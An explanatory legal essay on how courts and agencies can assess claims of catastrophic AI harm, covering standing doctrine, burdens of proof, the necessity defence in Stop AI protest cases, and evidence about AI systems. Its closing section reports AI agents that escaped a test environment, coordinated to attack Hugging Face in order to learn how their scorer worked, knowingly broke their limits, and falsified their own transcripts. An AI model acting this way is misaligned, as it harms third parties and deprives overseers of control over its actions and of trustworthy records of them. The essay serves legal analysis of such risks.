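# How courts and agencies can assess claims of low-probability catastrophic AI harm

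## What a claim of catastrophic AI harm asks a court or agency to decide

Catastrophic AI harm means mass death or injury, or damage on a comparable scale, from one event or a connected series of events that an AI system helps cause. No AI system has caused such a disaster so far, but courts and agencies are still asked to act on the possibility by halting the development of a model, ordering safeguards or writing rules for a whole industry. The disaster is usually unlikely and unprecedented, and experts disagree about it. Judges and regulators have dealt with this combination before in nuclear power, toxic chemicals and particle physics, and they have tools for it, though none were designed for AI.

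Two sets of plaintiffs brought such requests to the same San Francisco court within a week in November 2026. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They want the court to freeze the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). On November 16, California's attorney general sued OpenAI alone over a past incident. In July, hundreds of the company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days.

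The state's case relies on past events. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The nonprofits cite the same attack, but their case for a freeze depends mostly on harm that has not happened yet. In September, attorneys already doubted that anyone could sue over such a threat in advance, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*.

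### The four parts of a claim

A claim of catastrophic AI harm has four parts: how the harm would happen, how likely it is, how severe it would be and when it would happen. An opponent can concede some parts and dispute the rest, and good evidence for one part may provide no support for another.

The nonprofits describe several routes to catastrophe in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026). AI could enable cyberattacks, help someone make a bioweapon, or begin improving itself until people can neither understand nor control it. Their evidence is strongest for the early steps of a loss of control. Besides the July attack, they cite reports of agents that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are evidence about whether agents evade their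 restraints, but they are almost no help in assessing the bioweapons claim, which depends on what a model adds to the information already available and whether the user could do the laboratory work. A defendant could also accept that every incident happened and still deny that such incidents could lead to mass death.

The most striking probability in the complaint is 25 percent, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in 2025 as the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". That phrase could include outcomes much less severe than human extinction, so a court cannot simply treat 25 percent as the probability that everyone on Earth dies, an outcome the nonprofits mention a few paragraphs earlier in the complaint.

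A more structured way to estimate the probability is to break the path to catastrophe into steps. The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, proposes three for extinction: someone develops AI more capable than humans across the board, that AI fails to share human goals, and humanity dies out as a result. An expert estimates the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have occurred, and multiplies the estimates. If the plaintiffs' expert estimates 50, 20 and 10 percent, the product is 1 percent. If the defence's expert estimates 10, 2 and 1 percent, it is 1 in 50,000. The two results differ by a factor of 500, but the judge can see how far the experts disagree on each step and ask for evidence on it.

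A claim of catastrophic harm needs separate evidence of how large the harm would be. Hugging Face found that the July intruders had accessed five customer datasets, which is far short of catastrophe, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). By contrast, the nonprofits quote Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. The warning is useful evidence that the company takes very large losses seriously, but weaker evidence of how large they would be, because companies have legal reasons to warn investors of the worst.

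The element most often missing from these claims is a time period. A probability means very little without one, because a constant risk of 1 in 1,000 per year grows to about 3 percent over thirty years. A claim may also give a date for something other than the harm. The nonprofits cite a Google DeepMind paper for the view that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people in most cognitive domains, could plausibly arrive by 2030. That date is for a capability, and the harm might follow at once, decades later or never. The timing of the harm affects the remedy, because a court can wait for better evidence if it has ten years to act, but not if it has only one.

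### How the law receives a claim

Procedure determines whether anyone weighs these four parts. Evidence is admissible if the judge or jury may hear it, and the judge also tests the reliability of expert testimony before admitting it. The admitted evidence is sufficient if it is enough to support the finding a party wants. Admissible evidence can still be insufficient. Courts generally admit a party's own statements against it, so a judge might well admit Amodei's 25 percent estimate against Anthropic. The same judge could then rule that an executive's round number is not enough to support a finding about extinction.

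The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle a question. The plaintiff bears it in an ordinary lawsuit, while under a licensing law it usually falls on the company applying for the licence. Evidence about rare disasters nearly always leaves some question unsettled, so the allocation of the burden can decide the case. The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be. Most American civil cases use the preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) that a stricter standard applies only where a statute or the Constitution requires one, or in certain other rare cases. California also uses preponderance of the evidence by default.

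All of this describes a trial, in which two sides dispute facts and a judge or jury finds them. An agency that writes a general rule works differently, as the dispute over leaded gasoline shows. That dispute ended in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Congress had let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency announced in January 1971 that it was considering limits on lead. It proposed rules a year later, took written comments, held hearings in three cities, changed its analysis, took comments again and issued the final rule in November 1973. The agency had to consider the available evidence and give its reasons, but nobody had to prove a case to a jury.

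Oil refiners and makers of lead additives then sued, which began the separate stage of judicial review. The judges asked whether the agency had met "certain minimal standards of rationality", rather than deciding afresh whether lead in gasoline was dangerous. They disclaimed any competence as chemists, biologists or statisticians. In this kind of review, called arbitrary-and-capricious review, judges check whether an agency considered the relevant matters and explained its choice rationally. The test is lenient, but a three-judge panel still struck the rule down, and the full court reinstated it by only five votes to four.

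For a long time, courts also deferred to agencies on questions of law. Under the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 case, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now use independent judgment about what a statute means. They may still learn from the agency's reading, especially where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, but it does not bind them. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) points out that the ruling left several questions unresolved, including how much weight "respect" for an agency's view should carry.

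After *Loper Bright*, courts still defer to an agency's fact-finding and policy choices, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs such review, expressly provides for it. Congress can also give an agency discretion by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", or by telling it to define a term. In one of the Court's own examples, a statute requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and leaves the definition of that phrase to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

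A statute might let an agency restrict any AI model that poses "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". If the agency decides that a risk of 1 in 10,000 is significant, a court will review that reading independently, unless Congress gave the agency authority to define the term. The court will defer more to a finding that a particular model poses a risk of 1 in 2,000, asking only whether the finding has a rational basis in the evidence, so a challenger will usually do better attacking the definition than the estimate.

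### Proving a disaster and proving a risk

Whether a claim about an improbable event can meet the "more likely than not" standard depends on what the claimant has to prove. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI system causes 10 million deaths. If the claimant must prove that the disaster will happen, the claim fails, because 0.1 percent is far below 50 percent. If the claimant must prove that a 1 in 1,000 risk exists, the claim may succeed, because a judge can be quite confident that a small risk is real. The risk is not trivial, since multiplying the probability by the loss gives 10,000 expected deaths, which is the average toll if the same gamble were repeated many times.

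In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit treated risk as what the agency had to find. It rejected the company's argument that the agency needed proof of actual harm, and its fallback argument that harm must at least be "probable". "Danger is a risk", the majority wrote, and it depends on both probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a greater harm can endanger the public as much as a greater chance of a smaller one. The majority was interpreting the word "endanger" in one statute, and no general rule turns every legal question into a question about risk. A family suing for damages over a death, for example, still has to show that the death occurred and who caused it.

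The risk must also be more than a guess. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the court let the agency order safety tests on a chemical if the agency had a "more-than-theoretical basis" for finding an unreasonable risk. That is a low standard, and it applied to a testing order, which costs a company far less than a ban.

Proving a risk is complicated because the decision-maker may be unsure how large the risk is. The table shows three states of mind a decision-maker could have about the same 10 million deaths.

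| What the decision-maker believes | Overall chance of disaster | Expected deaths | Is the disaster more likely than not? | Is a risk of at least 1 in 1,000 more likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is certainly 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | No | Yes |
| 60% sure it is 1 in 1,000, otherwise zero | 6 in 10,000 | 6,000 | No | Yes |
| 40% sure it is 1 in 100, otherwise zero | 4 in 1,000 | 40,000 | No | No |

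The last row is awkward. It has by far the most expected deaths, and it is the only one in which the claimant fails to prove the risk. The trouble is that "the risk" can mean two things. If it is a property of the AI system, which the evidence may or may not reveal, the decision-maker is only 40 percent sure that it reaches 1 in 1,000, and the claim fails. If it is a summary of everything the decision-maker knows, it is 4 in 1,000 and the claim succeeds comfortably. An adjudicator who asks for proof of a risk should make clear which meaning applies. Disputes about AI will often look like the last row, with a minority of credible experts describing a serious danger and a majority seeing little or none. (The table also leaves out model uncertainty, the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is itself wrong.)

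### Two errors to avoid

A court or agency would be wrong to dismiss a claim of catastrophic AI harm as speculation just because no such harm has happened before. Suppose advanced AI has been in use for five years without a catastrophe. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of five years without one would be 99.5 percent. If the risk were 1 in 20 a year, which almost anyone would call intolerable, the chance would still be 77 percent. A short clean record is therefore likely whether the technology is safe or quite dangerous, and it can rule out little except very high risks. Some disasters would also leave no later case in which to correct a mistaken dismissal.

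Tokson adds that an unprecedented event may include steps that have often happened before. One of his examples, the record of invasive species driving native ones extinct, is a loose analogy for AI and humanity. The evidence he had in 2024 that AI systems depart from their developers' intentions was mainly chatbots giving deranged answers and a sorting program that deleted its data. The incidents of 2026 are much better evidence on that step.

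He was criticising an argument from *AI Snake Oil*, a publication by computer scientists that is sceptical of claims about AI. By his account, *AI Snake Oil* argues that extinction by AI resembles nothing in history, so no one can estimate its probability, and that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". This is a view about who should bear the burden when the evidence is poor, and someone can hold it without believing that AI is safe.

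The opposite error, reflexive acceptance, lets a large enough imagined loss outweigh any weakness in the evidence. A court or agency can make this error while starting from respectable law. In *Ethyl* the majority wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". If a court applies that literally to human extinction, with 8 billion lives at stake, a probability of 1 in 800,000 yields the same 10,000 expected deaths as the earlier example. No expert can tell a 1 in 800,000 chance of extinction by AI from a chance a hundred times smaller. With a threshold that low, the evidence no longer affects the decision, and a litigant can win by describing a worse outcome.

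The method also doesn't reliably favour caution. A defendant could reply that the AI under challenge might prevent a pandemic that would kill a billion people, so halting it would be the catastrophic choice. When each side points to an imagined disaster, a court or agency can decide between them only by comparing the quality of the evidence.

Tokson's own proposal comes close to this difficulty. For uncertain catastrophic risks, he favours a "maximin" strategy, which chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome, regardless of how likely the worst case is. He applies it only where the risk is "nontrivial", and he accepts that the benefits of AI could outweigh the case for regulation. But his argument then depends almost entirely on whether the risk is nontrivial, and someone has to prove that it is. The judges in *Ethyl* limited their own scale, treating danger as the product of risk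 and harm only "within reasonable limits", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the ruling, *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. The EPA had found a "significant" risk of lead poisoning, not just a remote chance of something terrible. It based that finding on many inconclusive studies that pointed the same way, and ordered a gradual reduction in lead over five years.

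## Identifying the legal question and the degree of risk it requires

The EPA won *Ethyl* with studies that would not have won a damages suit over one child's lead poisoning, because the court in that suit would have asked what made that particular child ill. The success of claims about AI also depends on the legal question. Suppose good evidence supports the earlier example of a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI system causes 10 million deaths, measured over the next ten years. The table shows how that evidence would probably fare under five legal questions.

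| Legal question | What the law requires | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| May an agency restrict a product that will "endanger" the public? | A risk, judged by probability and severity together | Could succeed |
| May someone sue in federal court to prevent the disaster? | Harm that is "certainly impending", or a "substantial risk" of it | Doubtful |
| May someone sue in federal court for damages now? | An injury that has already happened | Fails, unless the risk has already caused some other injury |
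| May a private party sue under California's Unfair Competition Law? | Money or property already lost | Depends on the loss, whatever the size of the risk |
| Does the danger excuse a crime? | An emergency and no lawful alternative | Almost certainly fails |

### Standing to sue over a future disaster

Anyone who sues in a US federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can redress. A plaintiff who fears a future disaster has to show that it is imminent.

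The Supreme Court read the requirement that an injury be "imminent" strictly in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a statute that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, because they expected their own calls with clients and sources to be intercepted too. By five votes to four, the Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The majority found the plaintiffs' claim too speculative because it depended on five things all happening: the government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this statute rather than its other powers, win approval from a special surveillance court, succeed in intercepting something, and capture the plaintiffs' own conversations.

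Any account of an AI catastrophe also describes a chain of events. Tokson's three-step breakdown of extinction makes an estimate easier to check, but in a dispute over standing it also helps the defendant, who can argue that each step might not happen. A long chain is not always improbable, though, since five steps that are each 90 percent likely have a 59 percent chance of all occurring. The *Clapper* majority did not estimate the probability of any of its five steps and objected mainly to guessing what independent decision-makers would do. That objection weakens a claim that some terrorist will use a model to make a pathogen more than it weakens a claim that a developer will lose control of its own agents.

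In a footnote in *Clapper*, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a unanimous Court stated the two tests as alternatives. An anti-abortion group wanted to repeat an accusation about a congressman's vote, and Ohio had a law against false statements in campaigns. A state panel had already found probable cause to believe the group had broken that law, and the state commission handled 20 to 80 such complaints a year. The group could therefore use past enforcement as evidence of the threat. A plaintiff could offer similar evidence of past AI cyberattacks, but not of mass death caused by AI. The Court has never said what probability counts as substantial. A plaintiff who could prove a 25 percent chance of catastrophe would have a good argument, but one who could prove only a 1 in 1,000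 chance would be asking the Court for something new.

Whether people can sue over a risk also depends on the remedy they seek. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Court held, again by five to four, that the other 6,332 could not recover damages for the risk that someone would see theirs. The majority compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. On this reasoning, nobody can collect damages merely for having lived through a dangerous training run, though the Court left room for plaintiffs whose exposure to a risk causes them a separate injury. It also confirmed that people may sue to prevent a future harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial".

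*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the most helpful Supreme Court decision for a plaintiff with a catastrophic claim. The EPA had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and Massachusetts argued that rising seas were taking its coast. The agency replied that climate change affects everyone and that American cars contribute little to it. The majority answered that a widely shared harm can still injure a particular state. It wrote that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real," and that a court order need only reduce the risk to some extent.

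Taken alone, that sentence would support standing for almost any serious claim about AI. But Massachusetts had evidence that the sea was already rising and that it owned land on the shore, so its claim rested on an existing loss as well as a remote catastrophe. The majority also gave the state "special solicitude" because it was a state. A private group suing over AI would have neither advantage. The court's answer on redress applies best to AI, because an AI company will argue that its foreign competitors would build the same dangerous system anyway.

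### Adding up a risk across many people

An organisation can sue on behalf of its members, so a court might add together many small individual risks. The D.C. Circuit came close to approving this in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006). The EPA had allowed farmers to keep using some methyl bromide, a pesticide that increases skin cancer by thinning the ozone layer. The extra lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000 per person, by one estimate. The environmental group had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would get cancer because of the rule. They held that this was enough for standing, after ruling the other way earlier that year. They expressed no opinion on whether courts should use such arithmetic at all, and the group lost the case on other grounds.

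The arithmetic works because one member's skin cancer is largely independent of another's. In a group of 500,000 people who each have a 1 in 200,000 chance, the expected number of cases is 2.5, and the chance of at least one case is about 92 percent. If the danger is instead a single event that has a 1 in 200,000 chance of happening and would kill everyone, the expected number of deaths in the group is still 2.5, but the chance that any member dies is only 1 in 200,000, however large the group is.

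The reasoning therefore doesn't carry over to a risk that everyone shares. In the pesticide case, the risk to each member was tiny, but adding up the members made it very likely that somebody would be hurt. Adding up the members doesn't make a shared catastrophe any more likely, so the organisation is in the same position as any one of them. It could argue that judges should look at expected deaths instead, since 2.5 expected deaths are at least as bad as 2.5 expected cases of treatable cancer. That is a reasonable policy argument, but to accept it, the court would have to ask how much harm to expect on average instead of whether harm is likely.

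Later decisions have also weakened the original ruling. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to accept a statistical likelihood that an unnamed member of a large organisation would be affected, and required at least one identified member who had suffered or would suffer harm. An organisation suing over AI risk could easily name a member, since everybody is exposed, but would then have to rely on that one person's risk. The D.C. Circuit itself had grown doubtful by 2007, when it decided a case about tyre-pressure monitors, *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*. It asked for both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after counting that increase.

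A danger that threatens everyone does not by itself defeat standing. The Supreme Court explained in *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016) that the injuries from a mass tort are widely shared, but each victim still suffers an individual injury. The difficulty for a plaintiff who claims a risk of catastrophic AI harm is that the probability is low or disputed.

Some judges have let severity make up for low probability. In *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), a case about the risk of forest fires, the D.C. Circuit reasoned that a more drastic injury requires a smaller increase in probability to establish standing. *Ethyl* applied the same sliding scale to what an agency may regulate. *Mountain States* is the best authority for a private plaintiff with a well-supported claim of a 1 in 1,000 risk. But it predates *Clapper*, whose majority used no such scale, and it is as open to abuse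 as *Ethyl*.

### Using a smaller injury to get into court

A plaintiff may be able to establish standing without relying on the risk of catastrophe. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near two planned nuclear plants challenged a federal cap on the industry's liability for accidents. The Supreme Court found standing in the ordinary effects of running the plants, including small releases of radiation and the warming of two lakes, so it did not have to decide whether the chance of a meltdown was an injury. It then reviewed the cap and upheld it. A company whose systems have already been attacked by AI agents could try a similar argument. It would still have to connect its injury to the order it wanted, because the Court said in *TransUnion* that plaintiffs need standing for each form of relief. Damage from one cyberattack supports an order to improve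 the containment of agents much more easily than an order to freeze all frontier development.

State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing. The four nonprofits that want such a freeze sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the work was not preparation for the lawsuit. The *Clapper* plaintiffs made a similar argument about the cost of their precautions, including flights to meet sources in person, but lost because people cannot create standing in federal court by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly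 impending.

A nonprofit that spent $50,000 responding to frontier AI might therefore have standing in a California court but not in a federal one, even with identical evidence about the danger. California's attorney general can sue under the same law without such a loss. Being allowed to sue proves nothing about catastrophe in either case, and the nonprofits would still have to justify the freeze.

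### The necessity defence and *People v. Kaufmyn*

A defendant in a criminal trial has also cited the danger of AI in a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. The usual example is breaking into a cabin to survive a blizzard. In California, the defendant must prove that an emergency threatened significant harm and that there was no adequate legal alternative. The defendant must also have reasonably believed that the act was necessary, and must not have created a greater danger or substantially contributed to the emergency. The defendant must show that each of these is more likely than not true. A judge lets the jury consider the defence only if substantial evidence supports it.

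On Saturday, February 22, 2025, members of Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent ban on AI development, chained the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, which was closed that day. The public broadcaster KQED reported that one of them, Guido Reichstadter, said just beforehand that they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. OpenAI called the police, who, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and the police cited them and cut the chains.

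Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher, became the first member of the group to stand trial in the city. She and her co-defendants had openly admitted the blockade. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity and wanted evidence from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A member of the defence team had served him a subpoena in November 2025 while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that the court quashed the subpoena in December, but that Kaufmyn hoped to reissue it if the judge allowed the necessity defence.

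Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about uncontrolled AI, testified for the defence. (In Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI that spring, a federal judge barred him from discussing extinction, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).) The San Francisco District Attorney announced on June 9, 2026 that the jury had still convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot.

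Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", Mishaan said in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. August press reports conflict on this. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) lists only the other three convictions, while Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* still includes the business charge. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail but had to serve only seven because of credits. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, an order Mishaan planned to challenge. Kaufmyn began her jail term on August 14 and is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against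 AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026).

The public record does not show whether Begert instructed the jury on necessity. He had not yet allowed the defence when the trial began, and the prosecutor's announcement doesn't mention it. An Israeli news report, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), says the jury was not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. That would suggest the jurors considered the question, but it could equally be the journalist's interpretation of a guilty verdict. Russell's appearance weakly suggests that they did, since the dangers of AI have little bearing on whether somebody blocked a door. But a judge can hear an expert and still refuse the instruction.

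Stop AI had predicted that this would be the first jury ever asked about the threat of extinction from AI. The verdict is not reliable evidence of what the jurors thought about that threat. They may have doubted it, believed in it but concluded that Kaufmyn had lawful ways to oppose it, or never had the chance to consider it.

### *People v. Hsiung* and the problem of planning ahead

In *People v. Hsiung*, decided on April 30, 2026, a California appeals court explained how strict the emergency requirement is. The decision came less than six weeks before prosecutors announced Kaufmyn's conviction. The defendant, a co-founder of the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere, had led activists onto a chicken farm in 2018 and a duck farm in 2019, and a Sonoma County jury convicted him of trespass and conspiracy. The court rejected his necessity defence as a matter of law, according to the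 lawyer Simpson in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*.

The judges relied mainly on how well the activists had prepared. The activists had taken legal advice, hired a veterinarian to assess footage of the animals, and trained teams for different roles. Both actions took place during or just before a large activist conference in Berkeley. The court's view was that people who plan this far ahead are not responding to an emergency. The defendant had also not tried a state procedure that lets private citizens report animal cruelty and obtain official action.

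Kaufmyn's case looks weaker than Hsiung's on nearly every point. Hsiung wanted to help animals that were already on the farms, while Kaufmyn feared a future event. KQED reported that at a press conference nine months after the blockade, she described "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". Even if a court accepted this, a danger one to three years away leaves time to petition legislators, and a credible risk is less than an expected harm. Chaining the doors of a closed office on a Saturday also seems unlikely to have prevented anything, except by attracting attention.

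*Hsiung* does offer protesters a narrower defence, mistake of law. The court reversed two of Hsiung's convictions, for conspiracy and for trespass with intent to interfere with a business, because the trial judge had wrongly stopped the jury from considering that defence. Both crimes require specific intent, which a defendant might lack if he honestly but wrongly believed that necessity made the trespass lawful. Hsiung had opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor supporting that belief. One of Kaufmyn's convictions was for the same kind of trespass. A protester with similar legal advice could raise the defence against that charge, and the jury could accept it without deciding how dangerous AI is. The defence would not help with simple trespass by refusing to leave, for which the court upheld Hsiung's conviction.

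### Arguments for and against requiring imminence

Rules that require harm to be imminent exclude slow or uncertain dangers, however large. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 million deaths may not support a federal lawsuit, even though a certain loss of ten dollars can.

One reason to accept this is that predictions about the near future tend to be more reliable. A judge can check a prediction about next week against existing facts, whereas a prediction about the next decade depends on technology and decisions that do not exist yet. Another reason is that a danger that threatens everyone gives every voter a reason to demand action, so legislatures seem better placed than courts to decide how much of it to tolerate. Kaufmyn came to agree in part. After her sentencing, she told Gazetteer SF that her group was turning to the legislators in City Hall, because "they're the ones that need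 to stop those companies".

The main argument against requiring imminent harm is that a court trying to prevent harm needs to know how long prevention will remain possible, not how soon the harm will occur. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model in March that anyone can download and copy, and the evidence suggests that someone will use it for a mass attack within three years. The attack may be three years away, but the court can keep the model out of circulation only by acting before it is published, so a judge who waits until the attack is imminent will have no useful order left to make.

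Together, these rules can also keep a catastrophic claim out of court permanently. Before the disaster, *Clapper* may block a suit to prevent it, and *TransUnion* will usually block a suit for damages. After a disaster on the largest scale, a lawsuit may no longer be possible. Tort law normally deters carelessness partly through the threat of having to pay damages later, but that threat has little effect when no one may be able to sue afterward.

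These objections have much more force against strict standing rules than against a strict necessity defence. A person who claims necessity has already acted on their own untested estimate of the danger. If the size of the feared harm could make up for its distance, a sincere believer in any apocalypse could claim the defence, even for crimes much worse than blocking a door. Courts have shown the same caution toward climate protesters. A Washington appeals court ruled in *State v. Ward* (2019) that a man who had shut a pipeline valve could put necessity to a jury, but two years later the state's supreme court held that a pastor who had blocked a railway could not, because he had reasonable legal alternatives.

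A judge who grants standing has only agreed to examine the evidence. A weak claim can still fail after more litigation, but a mistaken refusal may mean that no court ever examines a serious danger. Courts have good reason to read "substantial risk" to account for severity and the last date on which an order could work, while still requiring evidence for each step. The Supreme Court has not adopted that reading. Until it does, many claims about AI will do better before an agency, which can study a danger without needing an injured plaintiff. *Massachusetts v. EPA* itself began as a petition asking the EPA to write a rule.

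## Collecting the evidence about AI systems

The companies that build AI systems hold most of the evidence a court or agency needs about what those systems do. This includes transcripts of their agents' actions, internal test results, training records and unreleased models. Outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to publish. California alleges in its complaint against OpenAI that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of more than 80 losses of control, according to Xinhua.

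A plaintiff usually gets records about an AI system through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Judges often postpone discovery until they have ruled on a motion to dismiss, so a plaintiff whose case is dismissed for lack of standing may never get the records.

An agency can start collecting evidence earlier by issuing a subpoena. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*,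 2026). Because this is a consumer protection investigation, it might show that a company described its safeguards falsely without showing whether those safeguards could prevent a catastrophe.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how well they prove what an AI system does.

| Kind of evidence | Who usually holds it | What it can prove | Main weakness |
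|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real incidents | The developer and the victim | That a system has behaved in a certain way outside a simulation | Incidents are few and much smaller than the feared disaster |
| 2. Controlled tests | Developers, government institutes, outside researchers | How often a behaviour occurs under set conditions, and what changes it | A model may behave differently if it detects the test |
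| 3. Outside audits | The auditor and the developer | Whether the developer's account matches its records | The auditor depends on the access it gets |
| 4. Developers' own risk reports | The developer | What the company knew and believed | The author has an interest in the result |
| 5. Scenarios | Anyone | That a path to disaster is coherent, and which steps need evidence | They give no reason to think the path is likely |

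The ranking depends on the issue in dispute. If the issue is what a company knew, its own internal report is probably the best evidence available. Scenarios rank last, but they are the only kind of evidence that covers the whole path to a catastrophe, since the higher-ranked kinds cover only the early steps.

Tests also vary in quality. Researchers have more experience measuring what a model can do than whether it will misbehave when it has the chance. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, describes tests of the second kind as "still nascent". A clean result covers only the behaviour tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. That result would not have helped predict the institute's own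 incident in July, which involved a different model and a different kind of misconduct.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best public account of the July attack on Hugging Face is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a colleague from another research group spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts.

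The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be hacked in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. In their recorded reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

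This is strong evidence for the first step in a claim about loss of control. Agents got around their isolation, cooperated in large numbers and knowingly broke the limits set for them, without any human telling them to. A defendant could not plausibly dismiss it as a single abnormal run.

It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI said it never intended to sell. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against cyberattacks switched off. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but presented this as a personal view. A court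 should treat that statement as an expert's opinion about the future, which needs its own support.

The investigation also shows how much an outside inquiry can depend on the company it examines. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, which excluded a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. It could also redact anything not already public, though METR says OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the report notes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. METR could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. A court could order the company to preserve that model and might let an expert examine it.

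The agents had also tampered with the evidence, falsifying some of the recorded actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trial runs, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can authenticate a computer record by showing that the process behind it produces accurate results. That is harder to show when the agents being recorded have edited the record. There was also too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. An opposing lawyer could question that reliance, since GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack.

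### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

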